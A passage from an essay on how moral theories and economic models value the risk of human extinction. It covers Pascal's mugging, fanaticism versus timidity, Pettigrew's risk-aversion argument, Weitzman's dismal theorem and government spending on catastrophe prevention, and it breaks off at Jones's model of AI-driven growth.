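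A planner who accepts this can't put a single number on the loss of future people, but she can still count the deaths of people alive now. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that 7.6 billion premature deaths would be a vast harm even if creating happy people had no value. In the technology example, however, such deaths come to less than one unit, because few people alive today would have lived for another century. If she counted only those deaths, she would adopt the technology.

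Other theories do give a number, but they count a life as a gain only if its welfare is high enough. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If the average future life has a welfare of 10 and the critical level is 8, each life contributes only 2, and the future is worth a fifth of what it would be under total utilitarianism. If the critical level is 12, each extra life of that kind makes the world worse. The future then has negative value, and a long enough future would make D negative, so the technology's added risk of extinction would count in its favour.

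Prioritarians give more weight to a gain in welfare the worse off the person is. As Mogensen notes, this means a bad life counts for more than a life that is good by the same amount. Suppose that every future life has a welfare of either 10 or −10 and that the bad ones count double. Survival is then good only if fewer than a third of future people have bad lives, whereas for a total utilitarian it is good if fewer than half do. Negative utilitarians, who count only suffering, would welcome the end of all sentient life. They have less reason to welcome human extinction alone, since wild animals would go on suffering without us.

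Animals complicate the total view as well. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, and many people believe that these birds' lives are worse than nothing. If humanity's survival means many more such lives, they reduce D and could make it negative. Some average-based theories instead favour adding any life that is better than the average of all other lives, including those of past animals. If most wild animals have had miserable lives, human survival could raise the average even if future people were slightly unhappy.

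Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives is therefore not enough to show that extinction is very bad, because a larger future increases D only if the average life counts as a gain. If the average life counts as a loss, a larger future makes D more negative.

### Values besides welfare

Some philosophers give reasons against extinction that don't depend on the welfare of future people. *Unfinished Business* develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. He denied that the happiness of possible people gives anyone a reason to create them, but he thought that humanity's adventure was worth continuing and that ending it soon would leave important business unfinished. This reason doesn't depend on humanity having a billion-year future. At a constant extinction risk of 20% a century, humanity would still have about an even chance of finishing a project that took three centuries. But once people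 had completed the projects that mattered, this reason would no longer apply.

Mogensen argues that whether Parfit's "ideal goods", such as the arts, favour survival depends on how one combines the value of different achievements. Francis Ford Coppola would arguably have had a greater career if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now*. Someone who judges humanity by its average level of excellence might likewise prefer a short, brilliant history to a long, comfortable one.

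Others say that humanity is valuable in itself and that we should preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. This would explain why many people want humanity to continue but don't want as many people as possible to exist. Mogensen doubts that humanity clearly deserves to be preserved in this way. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust humanity's end would no longer be a special tragedy. Anyone who wants to preserve valuable things must also consider the species that humans are wiping out.

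Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that all such additional values will sometimes conflict with the welfare of future people, and that defenders of these values have no plausible way to settle the conflict. He thinks it is better to base the case against extinction on welfare alone. Suppose a planner adds 20,000 units to D for the value of humanity itself. She will refuse the technology even if future welfare is worth only five units. But she must also prefer survival to extinction when the future would contain 19,000 units more misery than happiness. Adding only 100 units avoids most of that problem but is too little to change her decision about the technology.

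## Very large stakes at very small probabilities

A finite value for extinction is supposed to let ordinary benefits count against small risks. Suppose that engineers make the technology a million times safer, so that it adds only a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction and still brings its gain of 0.01 units. The break-even loss is now

0.01 ÷ 10⁻¹² = 10¹⁰ units

or 10 billion. On Bostrom's lowest estimate, extinction would cost about 1.25 million units, so the technology is well worth having. On his highest, 10⁵⁴ years of experience, it would cost about 1.25 × 10⁴² units, and even a one-in-a-trillion risk carries an expected loss of more than 10³⁰ units.

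Even if the planner gives the highest estimate a probability of only one in 10³⁰, it adds more than 10¹² units to D, a hundred times the break-even figure, and she must refuse. A huge finite term can therefore dominate a calculation much as an infinite one does. The finite valuation leaves some level of risk that she could accept, but if the highest estimate is right, that level is about one in 10⁴⁴, which is too small for anyone to measure.

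A planner who refuses the technology gives up a certain gain for a one-in-a-trillion chance that her refusal makes any difference to humanity's survival, so although refusing seems cautious, it is also a gamble.

### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue two years later. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses because the man is very unlikely to keep his word. The mugger then offers a 2,000-fold return, which he says would be worth the risk if there is even one chance in 1,000 that he is honest. Pascal replies that he trusts the larger promise less. The mugger points out that for any probability above zero, some finite reward is large enough to make the deal worthwhile. He finally offers 1,000 quadrillion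 happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Unlike Pascal's wager, this story involves only finite rewards, so objections about the arithmetic of infinity don't apply. The mugger's success depends on how fast Pascal's trust falls as the promise grows. If the probability of receiving a reward of size N is 1/N², the expected reward is 1/N, and the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. If the probability falls only as 1/√N, the expected reward is √N, and the mugger can always succeed by promising enough.

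The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall fast as the stakes grow. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others, so anyone's claim to be in that position should be less credible the larger the number. Yudkowsky objected that someone who reasons this way would have to keep disbelieving the claim even if the evidence for it were overwhelming. The objection matters here because, if Bostrom's figures are right, people alive today are in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others.

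Distrusting Pascal's mugger solves only part of the problem. Bostrom's estimates of the size of humanity's future come from astronomy and guesses about future computers, not from a stranger's promise. Someone can disbelieve the mugger and still think there is a small chance that the future will be as large as Bostrom estimates.

### Double or nothing

Swamping can also start with a large probability. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of losing all of it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play it repeatedly.

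Someone who puts a finite value on the world and maximises expected value should agree with him. If the world is worth 1 now, one bet has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. The same reasoning applies to the next bet, whatever the world is worth by then:

| Bets | Chance that humanity survives them all | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
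| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten bets the chance of survival is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. Expected value has risen by 22%, but all of it lies in the case where humanity wins all ten bets. If the player never stops, extinction is certain.

The first bet loses value on average if a second Earth is worth slightly less than the first, below 49/51 or about 96% of its value. That is a reason to refuse the bet, but it depends on the odds Cowen offered. With a bigger prize or a smaller risk, the bet would be worth taking again.

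### A chain of better and better gambles

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that the difficulty doesn't depend on maximising expected value. In their story, you are on your deathbed when God hands you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with a probability of 0.999. Once you accept, he offers 100 years at a probability of 0.999², and so on:

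| Deal | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| n | 10ⁿ | 0.999ⁿ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each deal multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of one per cent, which seems an excellent trade. But anyone who accepts all 50,000 deals will almost certainly die straight away.

The same chain of deals can be applied to humanity if the prize is centuries of civilisation and a failed ticket means immediate extinction. The first ticket guarantees one more century. After 7,000 deals, humanity has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving at all.

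The paradox follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some slight percentage fall in its probability.
2. Each deal in a suitable chain is then better than the one before.
3. If betterness is transitive, the last deal is better than the first.
4. The chain can be as long as we like, so the last probability can be as small as we like.

Someone who accepts the conclusion is reckless, because she will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Someone who rejects the first step is timid, because there is some prize and some probability of winning it where she would not give up even 0.1% of that probability for a larger finite prize, however large. The only other option is to deny transitivity.

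Without transitivity, a planner could prefer each deal to the one before and still prefer the first to the last. She could then accept every deal, pay to swap the last for the first, and begin again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it fair to count the paradox as some evidence against it. Rejecting transitivity would still give her little help in choosing a deal, because none of them would be best.

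### What recklessness costs

A reckless planner faces a problem that goes back to the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ units if that happens on toss n. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible result adds one unit to the expected value, and the total is infinite. But every possible prize is finite, so the game is better than any of its possible results, and a player should be disappointed whatever she wins.

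Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless view leads to a game like this, even if it rejects expected value. They choose each prize to be so large that a 1/2ⁿ chance of the nth prize is better than getting the previous prize for certain. The whole game must then be better than everything it could lead to. This conflicts with the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible outcomes, because the principle would then make the game better than itself.

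Recklessness also leads back to the infinite valuation. Suppose a planner prefers some tiny chance of a vast finite future to a good future for certain. An infinite future is better than a vast finite one, so she must also prefer the same chance of an infinite future to the certain good one. The argument works for any probability above zero, so any chance of an infinite future is better than any finite future for certain. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible and can either build a finite utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search.

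In practice the two aims might coincide, because a civilisation that survives and flourishes has the best chance of finding infinite value if it exists. But the reasons for acting would change. We would prevent climate change mainly to help future people search for infinite value, and the harm it would do to those people would hardly matter.

A planner who merely suspects that a reckless theory is right may have to be reckless too. Suppose that she gives some credence to several moral theories, each with its own utility function, and that her own preferences also follow expected utility theory. If she always respects what the theories agree on, then, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

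u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where every weight is above zero. If one theory puts no upper limit on utility, the sum has no limit either (unless the theories happen to cancel out exactly). She could avoid this by following only the theory she thinks most likely, but she would then ignore all the others, even when they agree with one another.

### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, you can either give $2,000 to a mosquito-net charity, which will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding the research has a minuscule chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatical donor funds the research, though Wilkinson admits that this goes against his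 own intuition.

But he doesn't trust that intuition, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people treat 1% as zero, their reaction to one in a trillion is poor evidence about what to do. These findings weaken the case against recklessness without making recklessness more likely to be right.

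The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value works well over a very long run of independent decisions, but people live only once, and not long enough for rare prizes to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so if everyone takes long shots, some will succeed. That reply may work for charitable donations, but it fails for extinction, because the first loss ends the series of decisions for everyone on Earth. If other civilisations exist, gains and losses might average out across them, but humanity could still be among the losers.

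According to Wilkinson's stronger arguments, people who reject fanaticism must either rank some pairs of gambles differently when every outcome in both is multiplied by the same amount, or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their choices. Their rankings must also depend on events they can't affect. Whether to take a gamble today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because that affects how much value the world already contains. On some views, people could know that they would prefer the gamble whatever historians discovered about Egypt, yet not prefer it before they found out.

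Wilkinson concedes that someone might reject his opening argument, a chain like the devil's, because its conclusion seems more absurd to her than its premise seems plausible. The arguments about scale and distant events are harder to dismiss this way. But they are arguments against timidity, and a planner could accept them and still find the St Petersburg problem just as bad.

### A ceiling on utility

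A planner can be timid without breaking expected utility theory by putting an upper limit on utility. Once the prize is close to that limit, making it ten times larger hardly adds anything, and she can refuse the devil's next deal. Suppose that v is the total value of humanity's future in units and that its utility is

u(v) = v ÷ (1 + v/1,000,000)

This is very close to v when v is small, and it never exceeds a million. However large the future might be, extinction can't reduce utility by more than a million units, so a one-in-a-trillion risk of it carries an expected loss of at most one millionth of a unit. The technology's gain of 0.01 seems to easily outweigh that loss.

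But the ceiling also limits the gain. If humanity is sure to have 10²² units ahead of it, utility is already almost at its limit and an extra 0.01 units adds practically nothing, so the planner should still refuse the technology. Suppose instead that she gives a 10% chance to humanity dying out soon whatever she does, with only a few units of value ahead. The gain would then count almost in full. It would add about 0.001 to expected utility, a thousand times the expected loss, so she should accept. Her decision depends on the possibility of a short future, even though she thinks a long one is nine times as likely.

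Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case. People in a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but their historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. One policy would help everyone alive if the records are true, and another would help only a few people, and only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world's value is already near the ceiling, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. The ceiling, which was meant to stop long shots from determining decisions, may therefore make the second policy better, even though that policy will almost certainly do nothing.

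A ceiling on value can also produce extreme caution about ordinary odds. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life is close to the ceiling, and you can choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and one hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If the ceiling is low enough, the first bet is better, because the extra hour of misery matters more than multiplying the happy years by 10⁷⁰.

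A floor on how bad things can get is even harder to accept. If the suffering of 10¹⁰ people for a year is already near the worst possible, raising the number to 10⁸⁰ makes the outcome almost no worse. A planner could then accept a coin toss that would either cause that increase or give one person a second enjoyable day.

Another objection applies to every timid view, with or without a ceiling. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it so that it saves 10,000 if it works, except that in 1% of those cases a fault occurs and it saves 999. This is surely better. She then changes it again, so that it saves 100,000 without the fault and 998 with it, which seems better still. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if the fault occurs. A timid planner may have to say that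 this is no better than the original machine. If so, she must reject one of the changes, even though each one multiplies the lives saved without the fault by ten and saves one fewer in the unlikely case that the fault occurs.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The other main way to be timid is to ignore outcomes that are too unlikely. The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. What the rule recommends can depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities, as with the thresholds that defenders of lexical rules have tried. And if two options are identical except that one turns out better in some very unlikely cases, that one is plainly better, but the rule gives no reason to choose it.

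Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which they call tail discounting. The planner sets a small probability, ε, and ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that badly, or at least that well, is no more than ε. She compares the options by the expected values of their normal outcomes and uses the extreme ones only to break ties.

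Suppose that, under this version, ε is one in a million and humanity already faces a one-in-1,000 risk of extinction. Extinction is then a normal outcome, so the technology's extra one-in-a-trillion risk counts in full. However, the planner can ignore a very large future that she considers very unlikely. Bostrom's highest estimate drops out of the calculation if she gives it a probability of one in a billion, but if she gives it 1%, it remains and she still has to refuse the technology.

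Near the threshold, tiny differences in probability can determine the choice. A chance just below ε of improving 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above ε of improving one life. And with ε at 0.00001, the planner would still give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize. A vague threshold might make these results less extreme, but she would need some reason to put it in one region rather than another.

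### When the future has no expected value

So far, each option has had an expected value, even if a tiny probability dominated it. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that humanity's future may not have one, even if every possible outcome is finite. He starts with the Pasadena game, in which someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

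1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

These terms can add up to any total, depending on their order. Nothing in the game fixes that order, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson's model of the distant future has a similar problem. In the model, people spread through space and form clusters of civilisation. As the universe expands, the clusters move so far apart that no disaster can travel between them. In any period, each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The more clusters there are, the less likely they are to all die out. Total value depends on the combined number of years the clusters last, and the lives in them may be good or bad on average.

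He simplifies the resulting probabilities into what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

where a and b are positive constants. Very large values are unlikely, but not unlikely enough. The good outcomes up to some large value V contribute roughly 2a√V to the expected value, which grows without limit as V increases. The bad outcomes contribute an unlimited loss in the same way. The total is infinity minus infinity, although no outcome is infinite.

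Even if the planner thinks this model is unlikely, mixing the Aquila game with any other prospect, at any probability above zero, leaves the combined prospect without an expected value. A planner who relies on expected value alone can't then say whether saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even whether an option is as good as itself.

The model is speculative, and such growth may be physically impossible. Wilkinson replies that we don't know it is impossible, and the model gives no probability to infinite survival. Some disaster might also reach every cluster at once, but such disasters may be impossible too, and a small probability that they are impossible is enough for the argument. These replies rely heavily on very small probabilities. Ignoring the far ends of the distribution restores an expected value, so this argument adds to the case for timidity if one can accept timidity's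 drawbacks.

A utility function that flattens quickly enough for large gains and losses would also solve the problem. The cube root of value, which is negative for bad futures, would be flat enough for the Aquila game. Wilkinson prefers to stay risk-neutral. He ranks an option's possible outcomes, cuts off equal shares of probability at the top and bottom, and takes the expected value of the rest. The option's "invariant value" is the limit of this number as the cuts shrink towards zero. For a symmetrical Aquila game, it is zero. To compare two options, he applies the same method to the differences between their outcomes at each rank.

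Under this repair, if good futures are somewhat more likely than bad ones, any increase in the chance of reaching them outweighs any finite benefit that is certain. The planner must then refuse the technology even at an extinction risk of one in a trillion, or one in 10¹⁰⁰, whatever it offers people now. The lexical valuation has the same implication, although she never called extinction infinitely bad. If good and bad futures are equally likely, survival has no value on balance and she can adopt the technology. Critics can also point out that invariant value breaks the independence axiom and depends on cutting both ends at the same rate. Wilkinson defends equal cuts because they give symmetrical gambles the value at their centre.

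### Risk aversion and hastening extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that a cautious attitude to risk can endanger humanity, although some people would expect it to protect us. He asks what follows if longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priorities are those that make humanity's future long and good, keep their values but become averse to risk.

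His model has four possible futures. He measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life and assumes that a long miserable future would be as bad as a long happy one would be good:

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a risk-averse planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 0.985 |
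| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A donor can do nothing, support a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or support one that raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. Since a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, supporting the first charity increases expected value by about a billion happy years.

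The last column uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which gives extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. The weight of an outcome is

R(chance of doing at least that well) − R(chance of doing better)

with R(x) = xᵏ. When k is 1, the weights are just the probabilities. Pettigrew's moderately cautious planner has a k of about 1.5, so she values an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

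With these weights, the long happy future contributes about 3.2 × 10¹¹ and the long miserable one about −1.5 × 10¹². Preventing extinction makes both more likely in the same proportion, and the miserable future now counts for nearly five times as much. The donor should therefore support the charity that hastens extinction. She should also welcome the technology's added risk, even if the technology brings no gain.

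Pettigrew goes further and argues that donors who don't mind risk may have to agree. Suppose a climber leads a roped group in which most people want to continue to the summit but some would rather turn back than risk serious injury. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could harm other people we should give more weight to the cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, so he concludes that a donor choosing for humanity should be too. But a utilitarian could reply that other people's attitudes to risk matter only if ignoring them makes someone's life worse. The climbers are also an odd model for a policy of ending everyone's life, because those who want to turn back hope to go on living.

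One reply to the main result is that a happy future might contain great art and science as well as pleasure, and that these have no equally bad counterpart in a miserable future. Pettigrew finds that with k at 1.5, hastening extinction still ranks first if these achievements make the long happy future two and a half times as good. With k at 1.6, it ranks first even if they make that future eight times as good. No choice of figure for the current probability of extinction changes the result either.

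The probability of a long miserable future matters much more. If that probability is one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, the miserable future's weighted contribution falls to about −1.5 × 10¹¹, less than half the size of the happy future's, and a planner with k at 1.5 should prevent extinction after all. Pettigrew offers little evidence for the figure of one in 10 million, and nobody could measure the difference between the two probabilities. The result is also less stable if charities can make a good future more likely if humanity survives. In one version of the model, a small improvement in that likelihood makes preventing extinction the better choice again when k is 1.5, but a planner with k at 1.7 needs a much larger one.

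The rule's main attraction is its fit with ordinary caution, but few cautious people would end the world to avoid a one-in-10-million chance of a terrible future, especially if they thought a wonderful one a hundred times as likely. This also counts against the rule. Pettigrew expects many readers to see his result as a reason to reject the longtermist's values or the wider ethical theory behind them, but he takes no side. Readers could equally reject this form of risk aversion, which doesn't prevent swamping anyway. Buchak's weights change how much a tiny probability counts but never reduce it to zero, so if utility has no limit, a large enough prize or disaster can still determine the choice.

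## Economic models that put a price on extinction risk

Economists can arrive at an unlimited loss without ever calling extinction infinitely bad, because a utility function that many of them use has no floor:

U(C) = C^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here C is consumption, the money value of everything people use or enjoy. The curvature, γ, sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of C, and when γ is 2, a common choice, utility is −1/C. In the second case, if present consumption is 1, doubling it raises utility from −1 to −0.5, and no further increase can raise utility above zero. But as consumption falls towards zero, utility falls without limit.

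### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that this function can break cost-benefit analysis when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be. He guessed that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He based these figures on 22 climate studies and a rough allowance for gases that warming soils and seabeds might release. He called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but his theorem doesn't depend on them.

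Suppose a planner expects the logarithm of future consumption to follow a bell curve. If she knew the curve's width, disasters would be so improbable that her calculation would give a finite answer. But she has to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true curve may be wider than she estimates. Once she allows for that, the probability of outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they become more extreme, which Weitzman calls a "fat tail".

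The value of a little extra consumption rises exponentially with the drop in log consumption. Suppose the probability of a drop falls with the tenth power of its size. A drop of 10, which leaves people with 0.005% of present consumption, is then about 1,000 times less likely than a drop of 5, which leaves them with 0.7%. But if γ is 2, a little extra consumption is worth 22,000 times as much after the larger drop. More observations lower the estimated probability of extreme disasters, but for any finite number of observations, value rises faster than probability falls once the drop is large enough.

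When the planner adds up over all possible disasters, she finds that she should give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". As in Schell's argument, the worst case determines the conclusion, but the infinity here comes from a utility function and a statistical method rather than from a claim about humanity's future.

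### A value of life for civilisation

Weitzman got a finite answer by putting a floor under consumption, below which everyone dies. He set the floor by treating a society facing its own end like a person facing death. The parameter λ is the rate at which the society trades consumption against that risk. If λ is 100, people would want about 10% more consumption to accept an extra 0.1% chance of death. Weitzman thought λ was roughly 100 for one person's life and presumably much higher for civilisation or life on Earth.

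When γ is 2, the largest share of consumption that the society would pay to remove a probability p of catastrophe works out as

pλ ÷ (1 + pλ)

In Weitzman's own example, λ is 1,000 and p is 0.5%, and people would pay 83% of their consumption. The formula gives very different prices for other values of λ:

| λ | Share paid to remove a 0.5% risk | Share paid to remove a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
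| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

The price is now finite, but it depends on λ, which nobody has measured for a civilisation, as Weitzman acknowledged. He called the floor ad hoc and defended it only as less artificial than the alternatives. He also thought it wrong to remove the problem by treating small, uncertain probabilities as zero, since that choice is just as arbitrary and pushes the price down instead.

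### Nordhaus's objection

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist known for his models of the costs of climate change, criticized both of the theorem's main assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If the utility function has no floor, the world should pay this even if the probability of a collision were one in 10²⁰, or one in a number with a million zeros after the 1. Real societies accept a tiny risk of ruin when removing it would be ruinous, so he suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's floor does this. If λ is 1,000, people would pay only a ten-millionth of their consumption to remove a one-in-10-billion risk.

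Nordhaus also argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat compared with people's aversion to risk. In his simplified version of the model, risk aversion, γ, must be greater than k + 1, where k measures how quickly deeper falls in consumption become rarer. To estimate k, he looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half made up 1.1% of the sample. He estimated k at about 4.2 for all the disasters together and about 2.4 for the very deepest. With k at 3, γ would have to be at least 4, which he thought was more risk aversion than people normally show.

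This is reasonable evidence about national disasters but weaker evidence about a worldwide collapse, because a ruined country can usually still trade with its neighbours or receive aid from them. Nordhaus also used ancient ice cores to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could hardly cause more than about 12°C of warming. But Weitzman had already pointed out that a limit on warming would not set a limit on damage, since nobody knows what even 10°C would do.

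His remaining objection is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policies. For example, the very worst asteroids should not affect anyone's decisions if no available policy could stop them, however much they lower expected utility.

Weitzman replied to his critics with an analogy about fire insurance. If one adviser tells you that houses like yours hardly ever burn down and an equally credible one tells you to insure, you shouldn't choose between them at random. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, gives an example in which full cover costs $200 a year and would pay out a sum worth $500,000 to you. You give a 60% chance to the adviser who puts the risk of fire at one in 10,000, and a 40% chance to the one who puts it at one in 1,000. The adviser you trust more thinks the policy is worth only $50, but the average weighted by your trust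 in each is $230, so you should buy it. The analogy works because a house has a definite price. If the loss had no limit, the slightest trust in the adviser who gives the higher risk would justify any premium, as in the dismal theorem.

### The value of a statistical life

Weitzman's figure of 100 for one person comes from a measure that governments already use. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Some researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay, and others look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. The main method in the United States is to look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's central figure for 2021 was $11.8 million,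 in a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The measure is based on small changes in risk, so it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for $11.8 million. It also covers only a person's own death, when other people survive. A builder who takes a risky job for higher pay expects her children and her town to outlive her if she falls. Her wage therefore doesn't measure what she would pay to prevent everyone from dying at once, which might well be more.

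### Spending on citizens alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this measure to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. Their risk estimates for the next century, mostly taken from Ord, are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

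They propose a package of measures that includes vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
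2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

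The least well-supported number is the package's effect on the risk, which nobody has measured. The estimate of 0.1 percentage points rests on the argument that, among a thousand worlds that fit our present evidence, the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On the cautious figures, and counting only benefits to living Americans, the package must cut the risk by nearly 0.08 percentage points for its benefits to cover its cost.

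The spending is also not proportional to the risks. By their own accounting, about $300 billion would go on biological threats and at most $10 billion each on nuclear weapons and AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. The biological spending can be defended separately, without guessing about unprecedented disasters. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

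Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of the calculation. A government that counted them in full might have to demand extreme sacrifices from voters for tiny reductions in risk, and they think no democracy could keep that up. They would let the government pay for things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, as far as present citizens are willing to fund them.

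If we count only present lives, extinction is less than twice as bad as a disaster that kills five billion of nine billion people, and Parfit's great difference between the two disappears. A planner who counts this way should still adopt the technology, because at $7 million a life its one-in-a-million risk costs $7 per person.

### The particle collider

The same multiplication gives less stable results when the probability is tiny. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert all the matter on Earth into more of its own kind. They had strong theoretical reasons to think it would not, and they used evidence from natural collisions in space to set upper limits on the probability. One team put the limit at two in 100 million.

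The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), multiplied that limit by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. Few people would be reassured to hear that an experiment would kill no more than 120 people on average. Another team's most cautious limit allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that the risk would have to be no more than about one in 10¹⁵ a year to match existing policy on radiation, even if future lives counted for nothing.

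In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. He multiplied this by an assumed risk of one in 10 million a year to get an expected cost of $60 million a year. The $600 trillion comes to only about $100,000 for each person then alive. At $7 million each, the expected cost would be about $4.2 billion a year.

Kent's 120 deaths are the upper limit allowed by the evidence from space, and the true figure could be smaller by many orders of magnitude. Posner's one in 10 million was an assumption. Shulman and Thornley's result could hold even if their favoured estimate were off by a factor of a few, but a physicist who trusts the theory behind the collider and one who trusts only the evidence from space could disagree about the risk by a factor of a billion. Their prices would then differ by the same factor, even if they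 agreed on the value of a life.

### Faster growth at the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for higher consumption. In the paper's simplest model, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance, δ, of killing everyone. People choose how long to run the AI, and if they survive, they keep their higher consumption for ever.

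They should carry on as long as

growth rate > δ × v

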